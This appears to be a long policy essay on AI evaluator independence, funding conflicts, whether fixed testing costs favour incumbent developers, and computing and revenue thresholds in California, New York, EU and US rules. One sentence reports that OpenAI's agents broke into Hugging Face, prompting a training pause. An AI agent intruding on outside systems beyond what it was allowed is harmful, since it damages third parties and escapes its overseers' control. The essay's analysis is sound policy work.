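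Current rules are weak on job ties between evaluators and developers. The checklist for AEF-1, the independence standard of the AI Evaluator Forum (a coalition of evaluators that includes METR and Transluce), covers whether staff work for the developer during the evaluation. Bak-Coleman (2026) points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that this misses recent jobs and pending offers. One evaluator took part in METR's assessment of Anthropic while discussing a job with Anthropic, and the checklist recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. By contrast, the scientific journal PNAS treats interests from the previous four years as relevant.

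Bak-Coleman also notes that AEF-1 doesn't expressly prohibit a developer from controlling an evaluator that tests its competitor. Anthropic invested in Goodfire, an AI research company, in 2025, and Goodfire became one of OpenAI's embedded assessors in 2026. If Anthropic still holds its stake, the standard would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar Goodfire from assessing OpenAI. Nothing public shows that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, and any bias from the investment would be against OpenAI.

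Alarmism would lead a study to overstate danger, while closeness to industry would lead it to understate danger, so the two charges can't both explain the same finding. The evidence for either charge is mostly about relationships rather than results. The Active Site laboratory trial, funded in part by a pandemic-prevention charity, is a counterexample to the charge of alarmism, because its reassuring result can't be what the charity wanted if it was seeking alarm. The Frontier Model Forum, the trial's industry funder, presumably welcomed that result. Having funders with opposing interests is a decent protection against bias, because neither can easily steer a study without the other noticing.

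Donors generally have less power over findings than developers do, because they can't withdraw access to the model. They have more influence over which questions evaluators ask, as Open Philanthropy's preference for tests of AI agents showed. A foundation worried about losing control of AI may pay for many studies of deceptive models and few of ordinary fraud. Even if each study were honest, together they could give a skewed picture of the risks.

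### Governments with political aims

A public evaluation institute needs its minister's support for next year's budget, and ministers prefer some findings to others. A government might want a domestic company's models to look safe and a rival country's to look dangerous, or it might want to avoid a finding that would oblige it to regulate. According to Curi, the White House favours letting the industry police itself, and one official defended the companies by saying, "These people are not 12-year-olds." An American institute that reported an urgent need for regulation would therefore contradict the administration it works for.

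Governments also have strong reasons to want the truth, since they must deal with the consequences of a cyberattack or an epidemic, and civil servants are usually harder to dismiss than contractors. Political pressure is therefore more likely to affect what an institute publishes than what it tells officials in private. A government that dislikes a result can classify it, delay it or stop publishing, and the halt to CAISI's public reports shows how easily publication can end.

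Publicly funded evaluators still depend on developers for access, since OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold models even from AISI. Brundage and colleagues found little empirical evidence on alternatives to having the audited company pay, and declined to recommend one. With so little evidence, it would be a mistake to assume that public or charitable funding is unbiased.

### Ranking the safeguards

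The safeguards in Gujarat reinforced one another, but developers and governments will probably adopt them for AI one at a time. The best order at present is guaranteed access first, then publication rights, back-checks, assignment by a neutral body, and finally fixed fees.

Guaranteed access should be the first priority because every kind of evaluator lacks it, whoever pays. A useful guarantee would cover the final model, a version without safeguards, a minimum testing period and the evaluator's right to follow a lead outside the original scope. It would have to bind the developer through law or a contract that the developer couldn't cancel after a bad report. Evaluators can't do good work with poor access, but more access would not ensure good work, a point that Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes in its title.

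Publication rights are nearly as important and much easier to grant. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), under which evaluators would keep full editorial control and be open about their methods, findings, access and terms. Developers have a legitimate interest in removing details that would help attackers or competitors, but an evaluator can state publicly whether the cuts were reasonable, as METR has done for one Anthropic document. Publication also exposes lenient work to criticism, which raises d in the formula.

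Back-checks raise the expected loss from leniency further. If a second team repeated one evaluation in five and always caught leniency, the expected loss in the earlier example would be $1 million, well above the $300,000 gain. Automated tests suit this method because a saved model, unlike a factory, stays the same between checks. Repeating 200 out of 1,000 hacking runs, at AISI's average of about $10 each, would cost about $2,000 in model use, plus staff time. Laboratory trials are too expensive to repeat routinely, so a second team would have to check the data and analysis instead.

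Assignment by a neutral body addresses the conflict of interest most directly, since an evaluator gains nothing from pleasing a developer that can't choose its evaluators. It ranks fourth only because there are so few evaluators. A random draw might send deception specialists to assess a biological risk, and each new team would need weeks to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors need this kind of preparation. Assigning evaluators within each speciality for two or three years could work now, and this safeguard should rank higher as the field grows.

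Fixed fees alone do the least to prevent payers from influencing findings. Duflo and colleagues reasoned that unmonitored auditors would keep any extra pay or return some of it to their clients, and several AI evaluators already refuse fees that depend on results. The size of the fee still matters. Factories in Gujarat paid about 60% of the cost of a proper audit, and a developer that pays for only part of the testing a model needs will also get an incomplete assessment.

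## Whether fixed evaluation costs favour incumbents

Thorough testing is more likely to give a developer a complete assessment, but it may cost more than a small developer can afford. If the cost keeps new firms out of the market, it protects incumbents.

A barrier to entry is anything that makes it harder for a new firm to enter a market than for an established firm to stay in it. Some economists define the term more narrowly, as a cost that entrants must pay but established firms never did. A testing rule that applies equally to all firms isn't a barrier in this narrower sense, but it can still reduce the number of competitors.

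### How a firm can gain from a rule that costs it money

Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, described how a dominant firm can profit by making its competitors' costs go up, for example by lobbying for regulation. A price war also hurts competitors, but the dominant firm has to lose money on it first. A mandatory product standard may cost it almost nothing. In their model, the strategy pays if:

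rise in the market price > rise in the dominant firm's average cost

Suppose a new rule raises small competitors' costs on every unit they supply. They sell less, and the market price rises by $3. If the dominant firm's costs rise by only $1 a unit, it earns an extra $2 on each unit.

Most of the cost of evaluations doesn't push up prices in this way, but it can still drive a competitor out. Hviid and Olczak (2015) showed in *Raising Rivals’ Fixed Costs* that an increase in fixed costs can benefit a firm that stays in the market, even when its own costs rise as much as its rivals'. Suppose three developers each earn $100 million a year before fixed costs of $80 million, which leaves each with $20 million. A new rule then raises each developer's fixed costs by $21 million, to $101 million. All three would now lose money, so one leaves. In a standard model of competition, the other two would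 then each earn $178 million before fixed costs and $77 million after them, almost four times their original profit.

This works only if a competitor is already close to leaving. If each firm had been keeping $50 million, the rule would have made all three poorer. Coate and Kleit, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, examined two well-known cases and found the facts didn't fit the theory of raising rivals' costs. They accepted that the theory was valid but judged its practical uses "extremely limited".

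Applied to dangerous-capability evaluations, the argument goes like this:

1. The cost of evaluations doesn't shrink in proportion to the size of the developer.
2. Entrants have to pay it.
3. It is large beside an entrant's other costs.
4. Entrants can't share it or avoid it.
5. Therefore, it protects incumbents.

### The same $10 million at three developers

Three hypothetical developers each spend $10 million a year on evaluations. That would pay for 15 staff, at an assumed $500,000 each, and leave $2.5 million for computing, outside experts and human participants. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that a developer keeps half of each extra dollar of sales after the cost of supplying the model.

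| Yearly revenue | Evaluations as a share of revenue | Growth in sales needed to pay for them |
|---|---|---|
| $30 billion | 0.03% | 0.07% |
| $3 billion | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| $300 million | 3.3% | 6.7% |

A large developer would probably test more models, but evaluation would still take a small share of its revenue. Suppose $6 million of the programme is fixed and $4 million recurs for each model. A small developer with one new model a year pays $10 million, and a large one with five pays $26 million, or 0.09% of $30 billion in revenue. The actual leading developers are even larger. Kahn (2026) reported in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year by August.

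The cost of evaluations clearly doesn't shrink in proportion to a developer's size, but it is much less clear whether it is large compared with an entrant's other costs. A new developer may have no revenue and pay for everything from the money it has raised. A $10 million evaluation programme would use 1% of the funds of a start-up with $1 billion and 20% of the funds of one with $50 million, though the smaller start-up couldn't afford to train a frontier model anyway.

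Estimates of what it costs to reach the frontier vary with what they include. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, put the cost of that much training at roughly $100 million in 2023. *SB 53 FAQs*, a guide to the bill, cites experts who put it in the high tens of millions. An extra $10 million would add 10% or more to either figure. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the whole investment behind such a model, including chips, other hardware, energy and a year of staff costs, at about €2 billion, of which $10 million is about 0.5%.

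The larger figure better fits a company that wants to compete with OpenAI or Anthropic, since it must pay for a research team, failed experiments and enough chips to serve customers, as well as one successful training run. For such a company, evaluations are a minor expense. The smaller figure fits a developer that rents chips for a single run and relies on published methods. O'Keefe and Frazier point out that better hardware keeps lowering the cost of computing. If the cost of the run fell to $30 million and evaluations still cost $10 million, testing would add a third to the cost of the run.

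### What compliance with AI laws might cost

The Future Society estimated the cost of complying with the strictest draft of the EU's AI Act then under negotiation. It assumed that each model would need five extra staff for three months at San Francisco salaries, plus an outside evaluation, documentation and a quality management system. The total came to about €0.8 million for a model trained with 10²⁴ operations and €1.4 million for one trained with 10²⁶. The developer's investment was about 33 times larger for the second model, so compliance costs fell from 1.34% of investment to 0.07%.

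The burden relative to investment was 19 times heavier for the smaller model, which is consistent with the argument about incumbents, but light for both. The estimate probably understates what an entrant would pay. The Future Society, which favoured stricter rules, counted only costs beyond the red-teaming that the affected companies already did. An entrant without a red team would have to build one. An incumbent that already tests its models voluntarily is in the position Salop and Scheffman described, since a rule requiring those tests would cost it very little.

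Rinehart (2025), a critic of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, asked several language models to read the bill and estimate how many hours of work it would require (*Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*). Their estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours for the first year and from 280 to 1,600 for each later year. At an assumed $150 an hour, the first year would cost about $160,000 to $420,000 (inferred).

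Asking language models for estimates is a weak method because their answers disagree. An earlier analysis from AEI, the think tank that published Rinehart's article, used this method on a proposed federal reporting rule. The official estimate was 333 hours for the first year, and the language models gave 280, 380 and 1,140. Rinehart's figures are also for a bill that required regular third-party audits. New York has since brought the law closer to California's and now uses revenue to decide which developers have the heaviest duties, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

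Even Rinehart's highest estimate is about 4% of a $10 million evaluation programme. Most of the cost of a testing duty therefore depends on whether the law requires particular tests or only requires developers to publish what they do. California chose the second, cheaper kind of law in SB 53. Its earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have required safety protocols before training began and yearly outside audits. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that legislators narrowed these duties in SB 53 and dropped the requirement to disclose testing details.

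AI could make compliance cheaper. O'Keefe and Frazier expect future AI systems to run automated evaluations, write transparency reports and correspond with regulators. They propose "automatability triggers", which would delay a rule until AI had brought the cost of complying below a set level. Automation would mainly help small developers, but it would save them least on the most expensive tests. O'Keefe and Frazier's claim covers only work done on a computer, and a laboratory trial with human participants would cost about as much as before. Small developers might also have to buy the compliance software from an incumbent.

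### What later developers can reuse

A new developer doesn't have to repeat everything the leaders did. If its model is behind the frontier, a cheap comparison with an already assessed model will usually be enough. In the sequence the Frontier Model Forum describes, the developer would move on to tests of single skills, and then to simulated attacks, only if the cheaper step before it was inconclusive.

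A follower could save most of the cost of evaluation by reusing tests that a leader has published. Suppose the leader spends $6 million of its $10 million on building tests and measuring human performance, and then publishes them. A follower that runs the full set spends $4 million, or perhaps only $100,000 if a simple comparison is enough. For the developer with $300 million in revenue, this would reduce the cost from 3.3% of revenue to 1.3% or 0.03%. The last figure is the same share that the developer with $30 billion in revenue pays.

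Leading developers also bear the expense of discovering what can go wrong. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, then published an account of the security measures it had adopted. A competitor can read about these measures without having a similar incident, although it still has to pay for its own security measures.

However, a follower can't copy everything. Developers and public institutes keep many of their best tests private so that models can't train on the answers. A follower also can't learn much by running dangerous-capability tests on a competitor's public model, because the model may refuse questions it could answer. For a fair comparison, the follower needs published scores from a version without safeguards.

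More importantly, comparison with an older model clears a new one only if the older model was safe enough. If the older model needed safeguards, the follower has to add similar ones and show that they work. In August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had critical hacking ability, so a developer that catches up with Astra can't avoid further testing by comparing its model with Astra. The cost advantage shrinks as a developer nears the frontier and becomes a greater threat to incumbents.

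### Delay, penalties and scarce specialists

For a start-up, waiting to release a model can cost more than testing it. Under an executive order of June 2026, developers can give the US government access to a new model up to 30 days before release. If a start-up has only one product and spends $10 million a month, a 30-day wait would cost it as much as the whole evaluation programme above. An incumbent can keep selling its older models in the meantime, but it may lose more money in absolute terms. If a new model would raise a developer's annual revenue of $30 billion by 10%, a month's delay would cost it $250 million in sales.

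The American scheme is voluntary, which limits the harm to start-ups for now. SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* (2026) quotes Rajeev Gupta, a co-founder of the insurer Cowbell, who doubted that any agency had enough experts to evaluate models at the pace AI is advancing. If the review became compulsory without more staff, developers would have to wait. An uncertain wait would hurt companies with little cash the most, because they couldn't plan how much money to raise.

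Government intervention doesn't always favour the leader. On 12 June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Claude Fable 5. LawAI, a legal research institute, says this was in practice an order to withdraw the model from the public. The order applied to a leading developer because its model was so capable, and competitors could keep selling weaker models.

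Penalties can also weigh more heavily on small developers. SB 53 caps them at $1 million per violation, while the RAISE Act allows $3 million for repeat violations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). A $1 million penalty is 0.3% of yearly revenue for the smallest of the three hypothetical developers and 0.003% for the largest. SB 1047 would have scaled penalties with the developer's spending by setting them at up to 10% of the cost of computing for a first violation and 30% for later ones. Developers must report a safety incident within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. To meet the 72-hour deadline over a weekend, a small developer may have to keep an outside law firm on call, while a large one will already have lawyers available.

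Specialists may be the hardest thing for an entrant to obtain. Salop and Scheffman cite an antitrust case in which an industry-wide wage contract raised costs more for small firms, which relied heavily on labour, than for large firms, which used more machinery. Competition for AI safety researchers could have a similar effect without anyone intending it. When leading developers raise salaries, a smaller competitor has to pay more for the same red team. Brundage and colleagues doubted there were enough outside evaluators to audit every frontier developer thoroughly. Since then, METR has placed staff inside Anthropic, and OpenAI has signed agreements with four outside assessors. If those assessors turn down other work as a result, a newcomer required to have an outside evaluation might not be able to get one in time, even if it could afford one.

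### Open-weight developers and universities

Developers of open-weight models have more to test and fewer ways to recover the cost. Once anyone can download a model, other companies can sell access to it, and its developer may earn nothing from most of its use. Users can also remove the safeguards, so a responsible assessment needs an experiment like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss. Few organisations outside the major developers could carry out such an experiment.

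Until recently, most open-weight developers could rely on cheaply comparing their models with a stronger one already on sale. This is becoming harder to justify. Open-weight models lag by only four to seven months in AISI's hacking tests, so their developers could soon reach the level at which OpenAI felt it needed its strictest controls.

Requiring the full set of tests could lead some of these developers to keep their weights private or stop training large models. Incumbents would then lose some of their cheapest competitors, and researchers would lose models they can examine freely. But nobody can recall a dangerous model after releasing its weights, so skipping the tests would be a bad way to preserve competition, and it would be better for somebody else to pay for them.

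Most university groups should be able to manage fixed evaluation costs. Very few could afford a training run of 10²⁶ operations, and most adapt models that a company has already trained. For an ordinary language model, they could run a cheap set of questions and compare the score with the original's. Costs are harder to manage for a group building a small model for one purpose, such as designing biological sequences. Such a model may be dangerous even if it scores low on general tests, and O'Keefe and Frazier note a continuing debate over whether rules based on computing power miss these models. A trial like Active Site's would cost about $450,000 in participants' wages alone, nearly half of a $1 million research grant. Without outside help, the group would have to skip the trial or give up the project.

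### What happened after Europe's privacy law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, is a useful comparison because it imposed similar duties on very large and very small firms. *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) examines its effect on companies that supply websites with services such as advertising and audience measurement. During 2018, the researchers repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular websites, appearing as a user in France, and recorded which suppliers each site used.

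One week after the law took effect, the websites were using 15% fewer suppliers. They were more likely to keep the largest ones, especially those owned by Google and Facebook, so market concentration rose by 17%. By the end of the year both changes had disappeared overall, but advertising, the category that regulators scrutinised most, was still 6.3% more concentrated than before the law.

The recovery is hard to interpret, as Johnson and colleagues acknowledge. Websites had been adding suppliers for years before the law, and regulators issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020. Some sites may have gone back to their old suppliers because they realised nobody was enforcing the rules. Stricter enforcement might have made the concentration last longer.

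The study suggests that regulation can favour incumbents for reasons that have little to do with the cost of compliance. The websites chose which suppliers to drop, and they may have kept large ones because they expected a better product or less legal risk. A hospital choosing an AI model might avoid a little-known developer for the same reasons, even if that developer could easily afford the tests.

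Certification could reduce this problem. A small supplier in 2018 had no simple way to prove that it was as safe to use as Google. Brundage and colleagues argue that credible outside audits would let customers and investors adopt AI with more confidence, and a developer without a reputation has the most to gain from that. The GDPR helped suppliers of privacy tools, such as software for obtaining users' consent, because it gave websites a reason to demonstrate compliance. Use of these suppliers more than doubled during 2018. They sold help with compliance rather than certificates, so the case supports only part of the argument, but it does show that specialists can gain customers from a new rule.

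A second study found much greater harm to small firms. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from July 2016 to October 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps fell by 47.2%. They estimate that the law reduces the value consumers get from apps by about a third in the long run, not counting the benefit of better privacy.

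Their explanation starts from a simple rule:

a developer launches an app if expected revenue > cost of development

The GDPR raised the cost of offering an app and lowered the expected revenue, since apps could earn less from users' data. In a survey of 650 German app developers, one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The law stopped potentially successful apps as well as bad ones, because developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed. The number of new apps that went on to reach 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell by nearly as much as the total number of new apps.

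The size of this effect is less certain than its direction. The law applied to any firm that handled Europeans' data, so Janßen and colleagues had trouble finding unaffected apps for comparison. The law also restricted what apps could earn, whereas a testing requirement mainly raises costs.

The effect on frontier AI developers should be much smaller. If an app cost $20,000 to develop, a $5,000 compliance bill would add 25%. A $10 million evaluation programme adds about 0.5% to a €2 billion investment, so it would stop only a company that was barely willing to enter. The app study is a better guide to what would happen if a law imposed expensive tests on thousands of small AI developers. Many would probably leave, and some of the best future products would not be made.

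### The argument over regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules or officials that are supposed to restrain it. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reported that Sacks also said the company was to blame for state laws that were damaging start-ups. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that working with start-ups had changed the company's views on regulation and on the need for a federal standard, according to Gizmodo.

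The dispute resumed in August 2026, after the investor Gavin Baker criticised Anthropic on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company aims for rules that would slow down the leading developers and give smaller ones an advantage. He said many of the rules it had supported exempted companies with low revenue or low spending on training. Sacks then compared any AI regulator to the DMV, the American office that licenses drivers and vehicles, and predicted that it would "create long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval".

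Kahn sided with Amodei, pointing out that San Francisco regulates restaurants heavily and still has more than 3,000 of them. The comparison shows that regulation and competition can coexist. But thousands of people can afford to open a restaurant, while only a few companies can train a frontier model, so losing one of those companies matters more.

The Civil Aeronautics Board, the former regulator of American airlines, gives critics a more worrying precedent. In 40 years it never approved a new trunk carrier (a major long-distance airline), according to The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026). The board could keep companies out of the market, whereas SB 53 and the current RAISE Act rely mainly on transparency and give regulators much less control over entry. The June order against Fable 5 was closer to the board's power, and LawAI calls it the start of a de facto licensing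 regime. Opponents of capture therefore have more reason to worry about who can block a release, and for how long, than about the price of the tests.

The large developers' lobbying doesn't fit a single shared strategy. AllMind's *Here's what's in the RAISE Act* reported that a political fund backed by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz planned to spend millions against the RAISE Act's sponsor. That is more than Rinehart's highest estimate of one developer's first-year compliance costs. If Brockman had expected the law to protect OpenAI from competitors, it would have been odd for him to oppose its sponsor.

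In September 2026 executives of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, objects that it leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose sanctions. An agreement this weak would hardly raise anyone's costs, which suggests that these companies wanted to avoid regulation more than to use it against smaller firms.

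By December, Anthropic and OpenAI were publicly asking for limits. The journalists Jim VandeHei and Mike Allen, quoted in Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026), took this as an admission that the companies don't trust themselves or each other. Political Wire added the possibility that "they just want regulation to cement their market position". Both could be true, since a company can fear its competitors' models and also profit from a rule that slows those competitors down.

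The accusation is most plausible for open-weight models. In July 2026 the chip maker Nvidia organised an open letter against restrictions on them. OpenAI and Google signed within days, but Anthropic, which had never released an open-weight model, did not. Anthropic denied wanting a ban, and Amodei later said that the rules should leave room for open weights while addressing their specific risks. Masnick (2026) was unconvinced, writing that Anthropic "just wants to ban everything that makes them good". Anthropic has real safety reasons for its position, but stricter rules for open-weight developers would also benefit it commercially and, unlike a general testing duty, would cost it almost nothing.

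## Which developers and models must be tested

Whether a testing duty protects incumbents depends largely on who has to comply with it. A coverage threshold is the level of computing power, revenue or capability above which a developer or model falls under the duty. When legislators set this threshold, they decide which developers bear the fixed costs of testing.

If they draw it too low, developers waste money testing harmless models. If they draw it too high, a dangerous model goes untested. A simple rule compares the two errors:

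test a model if p × H > E

Here E is the cost of the evaluation, H is the harm at stake, and p is the chance that testing would prevent it. California's SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic if it could cause more than $1 billion of damage in one incident, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. With H at $1 billion and E at $500,000, testing is worthwhile if p is above one in 2,000. Such a low threshold is a good reason to cover too many models rather than too few, as long as the testing requirement doesn't drive useful competitors out of the market.

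### Kinds of threshold

Training computation is cheap to measure. Developers plan it before they start, and a standard formula gives a good estimate:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula then counts only those. A model with 500 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens of training text would take about 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just under the threshold of 10²⁶ that California and New York use. A developer could stay below the threshold by using slightly less text or a more efficient method. The threshold's main weakness is that computing is only a rough guide to ability, so it misses small models that are dangerous because of their data or training methods and includes large ones that are merely inefficient.

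A revenue threshold is almost as cheap to apply, because companies already keep accounts. It identifies developers that can afford testing, but it doesn't show whose models are dangerous. A start-up could raise $1 billion and train one of the world's most capable models before selling anything. A firm near the threshold could stay below it by delaying a product or letting a partner sell its model.

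Spending on training is a better guide to danger than revenue, because training a very large model takes a lot of computing. But computing gets cheaper every year, so developers can do more training while staying under the same spending threshold. A company that owns its chips, or gets a discount from an investor that does, could also report low spending.

A capability threshold measures what legislators care about. Applying it is expensive because someone has to test the model, and the result is only as accurate as the tests. A developer could stay under the threshold by testing badly, since a small token budget can make a strong model look weak.

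Finally, an official can designate models case by case. This takes officials' time and any testing they rely on, but it lets a government use secret information and respond to a model that no rule anticipated. Which models are wrongly included or missed depends on the officials' judgement and on political pressure. A developer can't design a model to fall just below a threshold it doesn't know, but it can lobby the official or, if the scheme is voluntary, withhold the model.

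### California and New York

SB 53 sets both a computing threshold and a revenue threshold. The bill's text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A foundation model must be trained on broad data and suit many different tasks. The law would therefore not cover a model built only to design biological sequences, however much computing its training took. It also does not cover a company that adapts someone else's large model, unless the company uses that much computing itself.

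All frontier developers must publish a short report with each new frontier model, giving its release date, languages, intended uses and similar facts. They must also report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. None of these duties requires a dangerous-capability evaluation.

The heavier duties apply to "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Revenue from companies under common control counts too, so a developer can't avoid the threshold by splitting itself up. A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework, summarise the results of its risk assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also regularly send the state summaries of any risk assessments it makes of its internal use of frontier models, which outsiders can rarely test.

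Even these duties don't require any particular test. A large developer has to explain its approach to outside assessment, but it doesn't have to hire an assessor. However, California can penalise it for skipping a test it promised in its framework. This makes existing promises more reliable, but it also gives a cautious developer a reason to promise less next time. The penalties apply only to large developers, so California couldn't use them against a developer with $300 million in revenue, even if it published no report.

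New York's RAISE Act initially covered developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing for frontier models, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The amended version, which the governor signed in March 2026, uses the same two thresholds as SB 53. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text, from the New York State Senate, requires large developers to describe their methods "in detail" but, like SB 53, lets them choose the tests. It also exempts academic research at accredited universities in the state. This spares them the cost of compliance, though an academic model could be as dangerous as a commercial one.

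### Europe's testing duty

The EU's AI Act goes further and requires testing. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission but can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. Developers of systemic-risk models must evaluate them, including by red-teaming, and reduce the risks they find. They report to regulators, whereas California makes developers publish their reports online (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025).

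Developers can sign the EU's Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the law. Signatories agree to outside evaluations as well as their own, except for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. To use this exception, a developer must show that its model scores no higher than the older one on relevant benchmarks that are cheap to run, and must know enough about the older model to make a fair comparison.

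This relief is sensible, but it helps incumbents more than entrants. A developer knows its own earlier models well and can examine an open-weight model, but it can't see inside a competitor's closed one. An entrant without a suitable open-weight model for comparison would have to pay for the outside evaluation. Small firms can ask the European AI Office for support, and the Code allows them simpler ways to comply, but their size alone doesn't exempt them from testing.

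### The secret American threshold

The US federal government's *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking ability. The order concerns only cyber capabilities, so a model that was good at designing pathogens but poor at hacking wouldn't qualify. Developers can ask whether a model is covered and can give the government early access to it, but neither is required. The order rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence.

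The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that models could go unexamined under this design if major developers decline to take part or if the government defines the category too narrowly. The order doesn't define "advanced cyber capabilities". The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) expects the definition to emerge from the classified process, which would make it hard for a developer to know in advance whether its model is covered.

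The government finalised its framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models the framework covers and who has access to it as unanswered questions. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies that have read the rules are the big ones, and that the government largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A start-up can't budget for a rule it hasn't seen, so in this respect a secret threshold is worse for competition than a published one, even if the tests behind the secret one are better.

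The scheme may also grow beyond its threshold. In August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but didn't name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). If every developer felt it had to submit its models, the threshold would no longer protect small developers from delay.

| Rule | Threshold | Is testing required? |
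|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | No particular test. Large developers must publish a framework and follow it |
| RAISE Act (New York, from January 2027) | Same as SB 53 | No particular test. Large developers must publish a framework and follow it |
| AI Act (EU) | Presumption at 10²⁵ operations, plus designation by the Commission | Yes |
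| Executive Order 14409 (US) | Designation by the NSA's director, based on hacking ability | No. The government can test models that developers volunteer |

### Frontier models under the line

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed how much computing Anthropic's models had needed, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). His disclosure is evidence that the American computing threshold is already too high. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that had advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) quoted the phrase "considerably less" for many of them and added that the count reportedly includes reinforcement learning. SB 53's broad definition of training therefore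 doesn't bring these models over the threshold.

Vladimir Nesov guessed that Anthropic used more than 10²⁶ operations to train Fable and Mythos, and probably Opus 5.5, but probably fewer for Opus 4.5 to 4.8. If so, Opus 4.5 to 4.8 aren't frontier models under the laws of California and New York, and Anthropic would owe no transparency report for them. Anthropic would still be a frontier developer if it had trained even one model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The immediate effect is small because Anthropic publishes system cards anyway, but the gap matters more for a developer that discloses only what the law requires.

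Nesov had earlier estimated 3 × 10²⁶ operations for the Opus 4 models. If they did stay below the threshold, that estimate was at least three times too high. Nesov follows these figures closely, so the error suggests that outsiders would struggle to catch a developer that undercounted.

By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions in SB 53. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them, how simple the test for coverage is, and whether outsiders can verify it. A threshold based on training computation is simple and gives developers advance notice, but it is hard for outsiders to verify. The department can only make recommendations to the legislature, so even an obviously outdated threshold could remain in force for some time.

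The gap will probably widen. Epoch AI notes that better software lets developers reach the same capability with less computing. If methods improve by a factor of g each year, the computing needed for a given ability after t years is:

computing needed = computing needed today ÷ gᵗ

Assuming g is 3, a model that takes 10²⁷ operations today would take less than 10²⁶ in a little over two years. Nesov gave a more immediate example. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and newer methods are three times as efficient, a developer could now match it with about 10²⁶, the American threshold.

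The EU's lower threshold would cover any Claude model trained with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations. But at the same assumed rate of progress, a threshold ten times lower would stay useful for only about two years longer. It would also cover more models that are well behind the frontier, so lowering the threshold makes most sense if the first test required above it is cheap.

Kaplan's article is mainly about another measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each limit only when they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Regulators could also use loss to decide which models to test. It would reflect improvements in pretraining methods, which a count of operations doesn't capture,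 and developers already measure it. But it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve science problems, so a model could become much better at hacking with no change in its loss. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it, and the same caution applies to a testing threshold.

### Distilled models

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The new model can gain much of the stronger one's ability with far less computing. If a developer trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and distils it into a smaller one with 2 × 10²⁵, the smaller model falls below the American threshold but above the European one. This may already be happening. Nesov speculated that Opus 4.8 was partly distilled from a larger Anthropic model.

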